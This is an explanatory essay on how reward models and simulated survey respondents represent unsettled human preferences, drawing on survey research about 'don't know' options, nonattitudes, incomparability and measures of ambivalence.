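# How Machine Models of Human Preference Handle Ambivalence and Indecision

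## What an unsettled preference is, and how machines model preferences

A preference is a judgment that ranks one option above another. Several kinds of software now try to predict such judgments. Polling researchers have language models answer surveys in the role of particular people, AI developers train chatbots on human verdicts about which of two replies is better, and some programs make choices on a user's behalf. Prediction is most straightforward when the person has a ranking to predict, but quite often she has none, or her ranking changes from day to day or holds only under some condition. In each of these cases she has an unsettled preference, meaning that she lacks a single, stable, unconditional ranking of the options.

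Suppose a town can afford one project, either a new bus line or longer library hours, and a pollster asks a resident which she would rather have. She hesitates. The hesitation could be any of at least six things:

- She may be indifferent. The projects look equally good to her, and a slightly better version of either would decide the matter.
- The projects may be incomparable for her. She ranks neither above the other but doesn't consider them equal, so a slightly better version of one would not decide the matter.
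- She may be ambivalent, which means holding positive and negative evaluations of the same thing at once. The bus would take her to work, and it would also run under her bedroom window until midnight. Ambivalence concerns one option at a time (psychologists have formulas for measuring it), so she can have mixed feelings about the bus and still clearly want it more than the library.
- She may never have thought about it. If she says "the bus" anyway, to get on with the interview, her answer is what survey researchers call a nonattitude.
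- Her answer may be conditional. She wants the bus if it runs on Sundays and the library if it doesn't, and the pollster hasn't told her which.
- She may not want to be the one who decides. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, cite psychological research in which people facing moral choices "do not want to play god" and would prefer someone or something else to take responsibility.

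These six cases call for different responses. If she is indifferent, the council can please her with either project. If her answer is conditional, someone should look up the Sunday timetable. A forced-choice question, which accepts only "bus" or "library", records all six cases the same way. Adding an indecision option, such as "don't know" or "flip a coin", distinguishes them a little better, although "don't know" can still mean several of them.

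### The small-improvement test

Indifference and incomparability are hard to tell apart because in both cases the person says she prefers neither option. A small improvement to one option can separate them. Let L be the library plan, B the bus line, and L+ the library plan with an extra hour on Thursday evenings. The resident ranks neither L nor B above the other, but she thinks L+ is better than L. The pollster then asks her to compare L+ with B. If L and B were equally good to her, she would have to prefer L+ to B, because L+ is better than something exactly as good as B. If she still prefers neither, L and B are incomparable for her.

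She may be undecided only because she can't work out that the bus is better for her. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) gives a case that is hard to explain by ignorance. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. Her own judgment settles what tastes better to her, so there is no hidden fact for her to miss. A sceptic could accept this about drinks but still blame ignorance when the choice is between careers or bus lines, where people can be wrong about what is good for them. Chang replies with a hiring committee that has studied two candidates' work exhaustively and still finds neither more talented. That example seems weaker because the committee could have missed something, but the coffee case is enough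 to establish that the state exists. How common it is on the questions pollsters ask is an empirical matter. Chang's essay *Hard Choices* also addresses a practical difficulty with the test, which is that her continued indecision is evidence only if the improvement is big enough for her to notice.

Chang argues that such options can still be compared. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they aren't equally creative either. Mozart is plainly comparable with a very bad sculptor, and a long series of tiny improvements, each in a single respect, leads from that sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang finds it implausible that one tiny improvement could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable by a fourth relation besides "better", "worse" and "equally good", called parity. The argument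 looks uncomfortably like the old puzzle about how many hairs make a man not bald, though Chang spends a good part of the paper denying that it is the same kind of argument. The dispute matters little for modelling, because options on a par and options beyond comparison give the same result in the test. The word "incomparability" can cover both.

Standard theories of choice rule out unsettled preferences by assuming completeness, which means that for any options A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. If both hold, the person is indifferent. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of utility theory without this assumption. A utility function assigns each option a number. In the usual theory, A gets a higher number than B if and only if the person prefers A. Without completeness, a preferred option still gets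 a higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference, because incomparable options must also get numbers.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites empirical evidence from Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) that the assumption is false of actual people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps in preference that knowledge or reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing closes. A model can reasonably aim to predict the resident's answer if she only needs to think for a minute, but if her gap could close in several ways or never, there is no hidden answer to find, and any answer the model gives is made up.

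### Simulated respondents and reward models

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers survey questions as a described person. The prompt contains the description, or persona, such as a 44-year-old woman who works as a nurse, rents a flat in a small town and has no car, followed by the survey question and its answer options. The model gives a probability for each option, and the researcher either draws an answer at random according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one. A probability of 60% for the bus may mean only that many different people fit the description and that most of them want the bus. This is estimation uncertainty, a model's uncertainty about what a person prefers, and it can exist even when every one of those people is quite certain what they want.

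A reward model gives a score to a piece of text, usually a chatbot's reply, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. The scores come from human comparisons. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the typical dataset as a collection of triplets: a context, the response that won and the response that lost. To turn wins and losses into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry:

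P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten to every score does not change the probabilities.

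The formula rests on strong assumptions. It requires every comparison to have a winner, so it doesn't allow ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this first among the model's limitations, though extensions with ties exist. The formula also uses one number to sum up everything about a reply, from accuracy to tone. Because these numbers rank all replies in a single order, the formula can't represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. People's preferences are sometimes circular when different qualities dominate different comparisons, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

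Suppose the resident must always choose, and picks at random when two options are incomparable to her. She then takes L over B half the time and L+ over B half the time, but takes L+ over L nearly always, say 95% of the time. No three scores can produce those figures, because the two even splits require L, L+ and B to have the same score, while the 95% requires L+ to score well above L. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training in such a case moves toward the closest probabilities the formula can express, as measured by KL divergence. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the result is a 66% chance that L+ beats B, a 34% chance that L beats B, and a 79% chance that L+ beats L. The fitted model contains two preferences that the resident does not have, one for the improved library over the bus and one for the bus over the original library.

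This also applies beyond Bradley–Terry. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that any system that maximises a single reward function presupposes completeness, so it cannot flag a pair of options as incomparable. Engineers sometimes keep the objectives separate and list every option that no other option beats on all counts. Wang points out that this doesn't help either, because the list doesn't distinguish incomparable pairs from equal ones, or even from pairs where anyone would have an obvious preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend further study of richer representations, such as scores that are ranges instead of points.

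Conditional answers cause a different error when nobody records the condition. Suppose that in six comparisons out of ten the resident assumes there will be no Sunday bus, and favours the library by 1 point on a scale of how much she cares. In the other four she assumes there will be one, and favours the bus by 5 points. The bus matters more to her on average (0.4 × 5 = 2, against 0.6 × 1 = 0.6), but the library gets the higher score because it wins 60% of the comparisons. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a general proof that, if preferences depend on a context the learner does not observe and the pairs are drawn uniformly, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their average probability of winning, regardless of how strong the preferences are.

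### Four steps at which an unsettled preference can disappear

The formula is only one of the places where indecision gets lost. Imagine 100 residents, of whom 40 want the library, 30 want the bus and 30 are undecided. The 30 can disappear at any of four steps:

1. The question. The pollster offers no indecision option, and the 30 have to tick something. If they tick at random, the poll shows about 55 for the library and 45 for the bus.
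2. Data cleaning. The pollster offers "don't know" and 30 people choose it, but the analyst deletes their answers before fitting a model. What remains is 40 against 30, or 57% to 43%.
3. The model. The analyst keeps the 30 answers, but the model has no way to represent them. Bradley–Terry in its plain form accepts only wins and losses, so someone has to delete, split or relabel every undecided answer first.
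4. The output or decision rule. The model gives 40% to the library, 30% to the bus and 30% to "don't know", and the program reports only the likeliest answer. Run it 100 times and it reports "library" 100 times.

Fixing one step does not fix the others. A "don't know" button doesn't help if the analyst discards those answers, and a model's category for indecision stays empty if the original question forced a choice. The loss is also hard to spot afterwards, because someone who receives a file with 57% and 43% in it cannot tell whether 30 people are missing or none.

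The decision rule is the awkward step to repair, because a program that has to act must do one thing. *The Specification Trap* (2025) considers a system facing values that cannot be traded off and finds three options: weight the values implicitly, break the tie arbitrarily, or hand the decision to a person. It objects to all three, and to the last partly because asking a person about each decision does not scale. That objection seems too quick for a case like the resident's. Asking her to make the few choices on which she is really torn is much less of a burden than asking her to make all of them, provided that the first three steps have preserved the information about which ones those are.

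### Disagreement between people and indecision within one person

An even split in a poll can mean that people disagree with each other or that each person is undecided. In one town, half the residents are certain that they want the bus and half are certain that they want the library. In another, every resident is torn and picks at random. A single forced-choice poll gives about 50/50 in both. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, the economists Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) distinguish an interpersonal reading of such variation, in which different types of people choose differently, from an intrapersonal reading, in which one person's choices vary. The first town needs a compromise or a vote, whereas residents of the second might be content with either project or might want more information first.

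Asking the same people twice helps to tell the towns apart. Nobody in the divided town switches, while half the residents of the torn town do if each coin flip is independent. In earlier experiments summarised in *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), people facing nearly the same choice again switched 20 to 30% of the time, and close to half the time on some tasks. A switching rate of 25% could mean that half the people flipped coins and the other half never wavered, or that everybody leaned one way and gave their favoured answer about 85% of the time. Inattention and real changes of mind also produce switches. Repeating the question several times per person, or asking people directly how sure they are, would narrow down the explanations.

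Repeated questioning of this kind is rare in the data behind language models. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), researchers building datasets of human labels have traditionally assumed that each item has one correct label and treated disagreement among annotators as noise to average away. Newer research treats the disagreement as information, but both approaches compare different people at one point in time, as Shvets (2026) observes in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*. Shvets instead had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment, then do it again months later. The second time, the reader put the boundaries in much the same places but changed the labels. One reader and three myths can't show how common such changes are, but no comparison between annotators would have detected this one. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) makes a related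 distinction for labelled data, measuring an annotator's own confidence separately from disagreement between annotators.

Theoretical writing also blurs the two ideas. Chang developed the concept of parity for a single agent weighing options. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explicitly reinterprets it for a setting with several stakeholders. This is legitimate, but a result about conflict between stakeholders is then not evidence about a person who can't decide.

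Reward-model data make the separation especially difficult. The labels reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions and disagreement about values, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), but all of these appear in the same form, as a winner and a loser. More data of the same form would not necessarily help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports Qin and colleagues' result that when annotators differ in their preferences, a finite set of pairwise choices cannot identify the types of annotator. Identifying them requires each annotator to rank three or more responses at a time.

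## The "don't know" option in opinion polls

The wording of a question is the first thing that can hide indecision, and survey researchers have studied it for decades. Most US polls on policy do not list "don't know" as an answer. Whether they should depends on why people would choose it. Some may have no opinion, while others may have one that they can't be bothered to work out or would rather keep private.

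### Converse's panel

Between 1956 and 1960, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed the same Americans three times, about two years apart, and repeated a set of policy questions. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that on a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If all 20 had answered by coin flip, about 10 would have done so. The expected number would be 13 if six people always took the same side and the other 14 flipped a coin each time.

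Converse found that people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. He proposed a "black and white" model, in which one group holds perfectly stable opinions and everyone else answers at random. He tested it on the question where he most expected it to hold, which was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business.

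The model assigns anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 to the random group, so it predicts a correlation of zero between switchers' 1958 and 1960 answers. Those who didn't switch are a mixture of people with stable opinions and people who answered at random but happened to repeat themselves, and for them the model predicts a correlation of 0.47. The actual figures were 0.004 and 0.49. The model fitted other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small number of people who really had changed their minds. He estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the private-business question, and he took the rest to have nonattitudes.

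The correlation of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose instead that everybody leans one way or the other, and that each person agrees with the statement with some fixed probability p in every interview. The chance of answering disagree, agree, agree is (1 − p) × p × p, which equals the chance of answering agree, disagree, agree, p × (1 − p) × p. So among switchers the second answer still doesn't help predict the third, even if nobody is equally likely to agree or disagree. The result counts against gradual conversion, but it can't separate people without attitudes from people who have attitudes and report them unreliably. Converse came close to conceding this in a note, writing that people with intermediate probabilities "are simply not necessary to account for the data".

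Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, reanalysed Converse's panel and argued that people's answers can vary between interviews even when their attitudes are stable. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviewed the dispute and ran his own checks. Among people who kept to one side of the private-business question, answers were fairly well associated with their answers on other domestic issues, averaging 0.45 in 1956 on a scale where 0 means no association. The figure for switchers was 0.09, which favours Converse. But Smith also found, as two earlier critics had, that education and political interest did not predict who switched in this panel, which is a problem for the idea that switchers are the people who pay no attention to politics. Converse's best reply is that some respondents had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview, and their answers on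 that issue were almost as stable as their party loyalties, which suggests that the questions worked for people who cared about them.

Converse also considered whether the switchers might be torn. He found this implausible, because the private-business question would have had to put one large group "in perfect and exquisite conflict" while everyone else had a clear view. He expected that a slightly easier or harder wording would move a torn person to one side, whereas a person with no opinion would go on answering at random. He did not run that experiment, and it would not have settled the matter, because a person who finds the two sides incomparable might not settle on a side either, as in the small-improvement test, and could go on answering unpredictably. Later theories of the survey response give inner conflict a larger role, attributing unstable answers to competing considerations that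 come to mind at different times.

### Filters and middle options

If people make up some answers on the spot, one remedy is to give them an easy way to decline. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested this with split-ballot experiments, in which a random half of the sample hears one wording and the other half hears another. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, report one that ran in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, in 1974 and 1982. Interviewers asked whether the local courts deal too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. For half the sample, they added a filter: "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?"

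| Answer | 1974, no filter | 1974, filter | 1982, no filter | 1982, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not harshly enough | 77.9% | 60.3% | 86.2% | 76.3% |
| Too harshly, or about right | 15.3% | 10.7% | 10.1% | 9.3% |
| Don't know | 6.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| "Not harshly enough" as a share of substantive answers | 83.6% | 84.9% | 89.5% | 89.1% |

The filter roughly quadrupled the share of "don't know" answers in both years and barely changed the balance between the two sides. The 22-point rise in 1974 is within the 20 to 25 points that Smith gives as the typical effect in Schuman and Presser's work.

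Respondents were randomly assigned to a wording, so the columns also show roughly how the extra "don't know" respondents would have answered without the filter. In 1974 the filter took 17.6 points from "not harshly enough" and 4.6 from the other answers, so about 79% of these respondents would have said "not harshly enough" without it. In 1982 more than 90% would have. If the 1974 group had split evenly between "not harshly enough" and the other answers, as they would by answering at random, the unfiltered figure for "not harshly enough" would have been about 77% instead of the 83.6% that the survey found.

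People who answer a poll question about the courts may be drawing on a general feeling about crime rather than an opinion about the courts. When Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two pieces of legislation so obscure that hardly anyone could have known them, 26 to 31% offered an opinion. Many seem to have guessed from the title. According to Smith, people supported the Monetary Control Act because they disliked inflation and thought the Act was meant to fight it, although it dealt with bank regulation. Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, ran a split-ballot experiment with three invented issues and concluded that such opinions come largely from the pressure to answer, which depends on how the question treats "don't know". A nonattitude can therefore be predictable. A model that simulates respondents might correctly predict that a person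 would support the Act, even though that person had no view of it until asked.

Schuman and Presser also compared questions with and without a middle position. Offering one made the middle group considerably larger but tended not to change the ratio between the two sides. The other experiment that Schuman and Scott report looks like an exception, but it changed the question's format as well as adding a middle option. In 1974, 47% agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. When the other half of the sample could also answer that men and women are equally suited, or that women are better suited, only 33% chose men. This second wording also removed the temptation to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. "Equally suited" is itself a definite opinion about men and women, so the people who chose it were not necessarily undecided, and the same is true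 of people who choose the midpoint of any scale.

### What happens to "it depends"

Neither wording of the courts question offered "about right" as an answer. Some people volunteered it, and the table in Schuman and Scott includes them with those who thought the courts were too harsh.

If someone volunteers "it depends on the crime", the interviewer can press for a side, which loses the condition, or record "don't know", which groups the answer with those of people who have never thought about the courts. A survey can instead give such answers a separate code. The Michigan panel did this, and printed "not sure, it depends" on the card that respondents held, between the agreeing and disagreeing answers. It coded "no opinion" separately.

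In Smith's tabulation, "not sure, it depends" made up 34% of the answers that took no side in 1956 and 41% in 1960. On the private-business question in 1958, 29% of the people who gave this answer were very interested in politics and 23% had a college education, compared with 16% and 4% of those with no opinion. Converse nevertheless treated both groups as having nonattitudes when he applied his model. The "not sure, it depends" category also combines two states, since a person who is not sure may need time to think, while a person who says "it depends" may need a fact.

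The panel also shows that a filter doesn't screen out all unstable answers. Its interviewers told people that nobody was expected to have an opinion on everything, and asked whether they had one before asking what it was. The unstable answers Converse found came from people who had said they had an opinion.

Smith also describes a wind energy survey in which interviewers sorted the "don't know" answers themselves. They judged that 45% came from people who could not choose between the alternatives, rather than from people with no position. Online polls have no interviewer to sort the answers or to hear one that a respondent volunteers.

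### The dispute over offering the option

Many survey organisations leave the option out on the advice of Krosnick and colleagues (2002), who analysed experiments from face-to-face and telephone surveys conducted around 1990. They explain "don't know" answers as satisficing, which means doing just enough mental work to get through the interview. On this view, many people who choose the option have an opinion or could form one with a little effort. Krosnick and colleagues found that the option appealed most to people with less education and to people who put little effort into the interview, and that people chose it more often late in the questionnaire. They then tested the quality of the substantive answers by checking whether people gave the same answer again later and whether their answers responded to a change in the question. If the option screened out empty answers, the remaining ones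 should have done better on these tests, but they did not, so offering it made the sample smaller without improving the quality of the answers.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, re-examined the effect of offering a "don't know" option in an online experiment on 4,810 US adults. They asked everyone about eight policies and allowed them to skip any question, but showed "don't know" to only a random half. Respondents without the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. Among those who had it, 15% of responses were "don't know" or a skip, and 38.5% of people chose "don't know" on whether to abolish the federal estate tax. Later in the survey, the researchers repeated three questions with the formats swapped. One respondent, who had said "don't know" about the estate tax and now had to choose, wrote to complain that the second answer was "forced and therefore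 invalid".

Elkjær and Wlezien expected forced answers to be partly random and so to pull results towards 50/50. The average pull was only one percentage point, which chance could explain (p = 0.12). But random answers can move a poll only slightly even when many people give them. If a share d of people flip coins and a share s of the rest support the policy, support moves towards 50% by d × (s − 0.5). With 15% flipping coins and 70% support among the rest, that is only 3 points. The courts question was a better test because opinion on it was so lopsided that coin flips would have moved the result noticeably.

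The effects were larger among the 18% of respondents who correctly answered at most one of five factual questions about politics. In this group, leaving out the "don't know" option lowered measured support for the infrastructure bill by 5.6 points and for *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had legalised abortion nationwide, by 7.2 points. Measured support hardly changed among well-informed respondents. On three issues (capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates), the predicted shift did not appear even among the poorly informed.

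The estate tax question produced the biggest gap, and random choices probably don't explain all of it. When "don't know" was an option, 39% of the poorly informed people who took a side wanted to keep the tax. Without that option, about 49% did. For random choices alone to cause that rise, roughly nine in ten of the group would have to be choosing at random, which seems too many even for this question. Either chance variation widened the gap, or some people leaned towards keeping the tax once they had to choose.

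These shifts also alter comparisons between groups. On four issues, the gap between the least and best informed respondents changed by more than five points depending on the format, and on infrastructure and abortion, which group appeared more supportive also depended on the format. Elkjær and Wlezien were motivated by research on political inequality between rich and poor. This result compares groups by political knowledge, but knowledge tends to rise with income, so the same distortion may affect comparisons between rich and poor.

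Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, raises a different worry, that people use "don't know" to hide views they expect others to condemn. A 1992 US survey used a filter when asking whether the federal government should see to it that black and white children go to the same schools, and 35.3% of respondents declined to take a side. Among those who answered, 49.4% were in favour. Berinsky fitted a model with one equation for whether people answer and another for which side they take, and estimated the correlation between the unmeasured causes of the two. It was 0.75, meaning that people inclined to answer were also inclined to support integration. Correcting for this lowered estimated support in the whole sample to 35.9%.

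Nobody can check that figure directly, so Berinsky applied the same method to New York's 1989 mayoral election, in which David Dinkins, who was black, ran against Rudolph Giuliani, who was white. The model's estimate of Dinkins's share of the two-candidate vote was 55.3% without the correction and 51.8% with it. He received 51.2%.

This is good evidence that some undecided voters were hiding a choice. It applies less well to school integration, because everyone who votes for one of the two candidates has to pick a side, while a person may never form a view on federal school policy. Berinsky's model is built to assign every abstainer a side. For overall support to be 35.9%, only about one in nine abstainers could have been in favour, which leaves little room for people who simply didn't know.

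Some of these findings conflict less than they seem to. Elkjær and Wlezien agree with Krosnick's group that the option attracts less informed people, and they accept that it also invites better informed people to save effort. The two groups differ over whether the answers lost from less informed people were worth having, and they measure this differently. Krosnick's group looked partly at consistency over time, and an answer inferred from the name of a bill could pass that test, because the respondent would probably make the same inference next time. Elkjær and Wlezien looked at the balance of opinion, which random answers can leave almost unchanged when the two sides are nearly even.

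Berinsky agrees with Krosnick that people who answer "don't know" often have an opinion, but disagrees with the satisficing account's implication that the balance of opinion should be the same with or without the option. Which of them is right probably varies by question. Dropping the "don't know" answers is harmless when people's reasons for giving them are unrelated to their opinions, as seems roughly true for questions about the courts, but misleading when people on one side have more reason to keep quiet.

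### Polls as a benchmark for models

To test whether a simulated respondent says "don't know" as often as people do, researchers need a human rate for comparison. The 1982 survey produced two rates for the courts question, 3.8% and 14.4%, depending on the wording. A model that said "don't know" 4% of the time would almost match the first rate but fall about 10 points short of the second. The comparison therefore only makes sense if the model gets exactly the options that people had.

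Polls can still serve as a benchmark for changes in opinion if the wording stays the same. Schuman and Scott found that both versions of the courts question showed about the same change between 1974 and 1982, so a model could be tested on whether it reproduces that change in either version.

A poll that never offered a "don't know" option is harder to handle, because its undecided share is unknown. Leaving the option out can also turn a plurality into a majority. In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, average support for the eight policies was 67.3% without the option and 58.8% with it, and three of the policies had majority support only when it was left out. A model fitted to the results without the option would reproduce majorities that depend on the answer format.

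A follow-up question about confidence recovers some of the information that a forced choice loses. When Elkjær and Wlezien asked people how sure they were, 98% of those who answered on abortion were fairly or extremely sure, compared with 79% on the estate tax. This ranks the two issues sensibly, but it doesn't reproduce the "don't know" rate. Only about a fifth of the people who took a side on the estate tax said they were unsure, whereas nearly two fifths of respondents chose "don't know" when it was offered.

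## Measuring mixed feelings about one issue

A pollster asks three women where they stand on legal abortion, on a seven-point scale from "strongly against" to "strongly for". Anna strongly believes both that a woman must be free to decide about her own body and that abortion ends a life. Beth has hardly any feelings about abortion either way. Carol is strongly for legal abortion and has no reservations, so she picks 7. If Anna and Beth report the balance of their feelings, both pick 4, the midpoint, and nobody reading the results can tell that Anna is torn while Beth is nearly indifferent.

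A single scale assumes that positive feelings rise only as negative feelings fall. *Relationship Between Attitudes and Evaluative Space* (Cacioppo and Berntson, 1994) reviewed research suggesting that the two can also vary independently. In this account, people with weak reactions of both kinds are neutral, while those with strong reactions of both kinds are in maximal conflict. The usual way to measure the two separately, which goes back to Kaplan (1972), is to ask two questions. For example, people rate how favourable they feel about abortion when considering only its favourable aspects, and how unfavourable they feel when considering only its unfavourable ones.

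### From two ratings to one number

Suppose that each rating runs from 1 (no such feelings) to 4 (extremely strong feelings). Call the positive rating P and the negative one N. Anna's ratings are (4, 4), Beth's are (1, 1) and Carol's are (4, 1). Thompson, Zanna and Griffin (1995) combine the ratings as follows:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The average, (P + N)/2, measures how strong the feelings are overall, and the difference, |P − N|, measures how lopsided they are. Subtracting the difference from the average gives Anna a score of 4 − 0 = 4, Beth 1 − 0 = 1, and Carol 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. Anna and Beth, who both scored at the midpoint of the single scale, are now three points apart.

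Other researchers combine the same ratings differently. Kaplan's formula, (P + N) − |P − N|, equals twice the weaker rating. Scott (1966) divided the square of the weaker rating by the stronger rating. The table adds a fourth woman, Dana, who is strongly for legal abortion but has some misgivings.

| | P | N | Balance (P − N) | Kaplan | Thompson and colleagues | Scott |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
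| Anna | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Beth | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Carol | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Dana | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

All three formulas score Anna well above everyone else, as intended, but they work less well at lower scores. Kaplan's formula gives Beth and Carol the same score, and the other two give Beth and Dana the same score, although Dana has a clear opinion and Beth has none. Like the midpoint of the single scale, a middling ambivalence score can therefore represent people with different attitudes.

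The choice of formula can also determine what a study finds. In *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, Priester and Petty (1996) describe two topics whose weaker side is rated 2. The stronger side is rated 5 for one topic and 2 for the other. Kaplan's formula scores the topics as equally ambivalent. The formula of Thompson and colleagues scores the evenly balanced topic as more ambivalent, and a formula that multiplies the two ratings scores it as less ambivalent. A researcher who expects people to judge ambivalent topics more slowly could therefore find a formula to support that expectation whichever topic people judged more slowly.

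*Ambivalence versus Valence* proposes using the positive and negative ratings as separate predictors in a regression instead of combining them into one index first. That seems right for most purposes, since anyone with both ratings can compute any index later.

### Computed and felt ambivalence

A person whose index score shows strong feelings on both sides may not feel torn. To compare index scores with how torn people feel, Priester and Petty had 323 psychology students rate their positive and negative reactions to six or seven topics, including legalised abortion, wall paint and their own mothers. About half an hour before or after, the students also rated how conflicted, mixed and indecisive they felt about each topic. The average of those three ratings was their felt ambivalence.

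The index of Thompson and colleagues correlated 0.44 with felt ambivalence, close to the 0.40 that Thompson's own group had found. It therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how torn people say they are. The other formulas did about as well, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.43. Priester and Petty's own formula did no better, at 0.42, so they defend it on the grounds that it fits the finding that the strength of the dominant side stops mattering once the opposing side is more than minimal.

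Among students who reported no feelings on the weaker side, those with stronger feelings on the other side felt less ambivalent (a correlation of −0.22). Priester and Petty suggest that someone who knows only one good thing about a topic may worry about bad things she hasn't heard of, though they acknowledge that others would call this uncertainty. Either way, feeling torn can partly reflect a lack of information, and the question about indecision probably increases this overlap between ambivalence and uncertainty.

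Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna (2002), in *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency*, ran three studies with Canadian students and found correlations of 0.39, 0.35 and 0.36 between computed and felt ambivalence about abortion. Two of the studies also covered capital punishment, where the correlations were lower, at 0.18 and 0.29.

Researchers suspected that people feel torn only when both sides come to mind together. In a telephone survey, they timed how quickly students answered the positive and negative questions. Among students who answered the abortion questions quickly and at similar speeds, a rise of one standard deviation in computed ambivalence went with a rise of 0.55 standard deviations in felt ambivalence. Among students who answered slowly or at different speeds, the rise in felt ambivalence was 0.19 standard deviations.

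This could simply mean that people who often feel torn have had practice answering, so Newby-Clark and colleagues also ran an experiment with 154 women who had rated abortion some weeks earlier. A randomly chosen half wrote out their positive and negative ratings three times before saying how torn they felt. Among women who strongly disliked being inconsistent, the slope was 0.77 with repetition and 0.05 without it. Among women who minded inconsistency less, repetition made no difference. Repetition had no detectable effect on the ratings themselves, so it seems to have made women more aware of mixed feelings they already had.

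The participants were all students, and the experiment excluded women with no ambivalence about abortion. Still, the result suggests that asking people directly whether they feel ambivalent can miss ambivalence. Anna could rate abortion (4, 4) and truthfully deny feeling torn because she is thinking about only one side at that moment.

### Why a torn person's answers change

If Anna thinks about different sides on different days, her answers should change as well. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, built a model of survey answers on this idea. Its basic unit is the consideration, which is any reason for favouring one side of an issue. They make three assumptions:

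- Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- A person answers a survey question by averaging the considerations that are on her mind at that moment.
- Which considerations come to mind is partly a matter of chance, but recent thoughts are more likely to return.

Anna might say "for" the week she reads about a woman who was refused an abortion, and "against" the week a friend gives birth prematurely. Converse would have counted her among people with nonattitudes, yet she had a reason for each answer.

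The model also predicts how often answers should change. If 80% of a person's considerations favour legal abortion and she answers from the first one that comes to mind, she says "for" 80% of the time, and the chance that she gives the same answer in two interviews is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. If three considerations come to mind and she goes with the majority, she says "for" about 90% of the time and repeats herself about 81% of the time. Thinking of more considerations makes her more consistent, but a person whose considerations are split evenly has a 50% chance of repeating herself however many she thinks of.

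Zaller and Feldman began with the well-known fact that people often change their survey answers. In a 1980 panel that asked Americans about relations with Russia and about government services, only 45 to 55% gave the same answer six months later, though about 30% would have done so by chance. Several theories predict this instability, so for a closer test they used a 1987 survey that interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. It asked about government job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and had people talk about each issue in their own words. Just after answering, half the sample said what had gone through their minds. The other half had to stop and think about both sides before answering.

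Between 36 and 48% of the people who explained their answers afterwards showed some sign of ambivalence, such as making remarks on both sides or calling the question tough. Among those who had to stop and think before answering, about 75% did. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education.

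Coders classified each remark by the side it favoured. Zaller and Feldman compared the balance of each person's remarks over both interviews with the stability of that person's answers.

| Remarks over both interviews | Same answer twice, explained afterwards | Same answer twice, thought first |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly split | 50–59% | 54–63% |
| All on one side | 87–96% | 73–88% |

The ranges cover the three issues. In theory, people with evenly split remarks should repeat themselves 50% of the time and people with one-sided remarks 100% of the time. The figures for people who explained themselves afterwards come close to these predictions, though each evenly split group had only 7 to 11 people.

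This evidence is partly circular. A person who says "more spending" in May, "less spending" in June, and justifies each answer when asked will have made remarks on both sides, whatever caused the switch. Asking for remarks before the answer reduces the problem, but the pattern is then weaker. Zaller and Feldman attribute this to coding errors, which were more common in that half of the sample. But they also report that in the least circular test, which used the balance of remarks within a single interview, the remarks barely predicted who would switch.

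Their explanation is that the relevant conflict shows up between interviews. Once the teacher started thinking about education, the case against big government didn't come to mind. This is plausible and agrees with Newby-Clark and colleagues' finding that both sides have to come to mind together. It also makes the theory harder to test, because a person who shows no conflict in one interview may still be hiding it from the interviewer and from herself.

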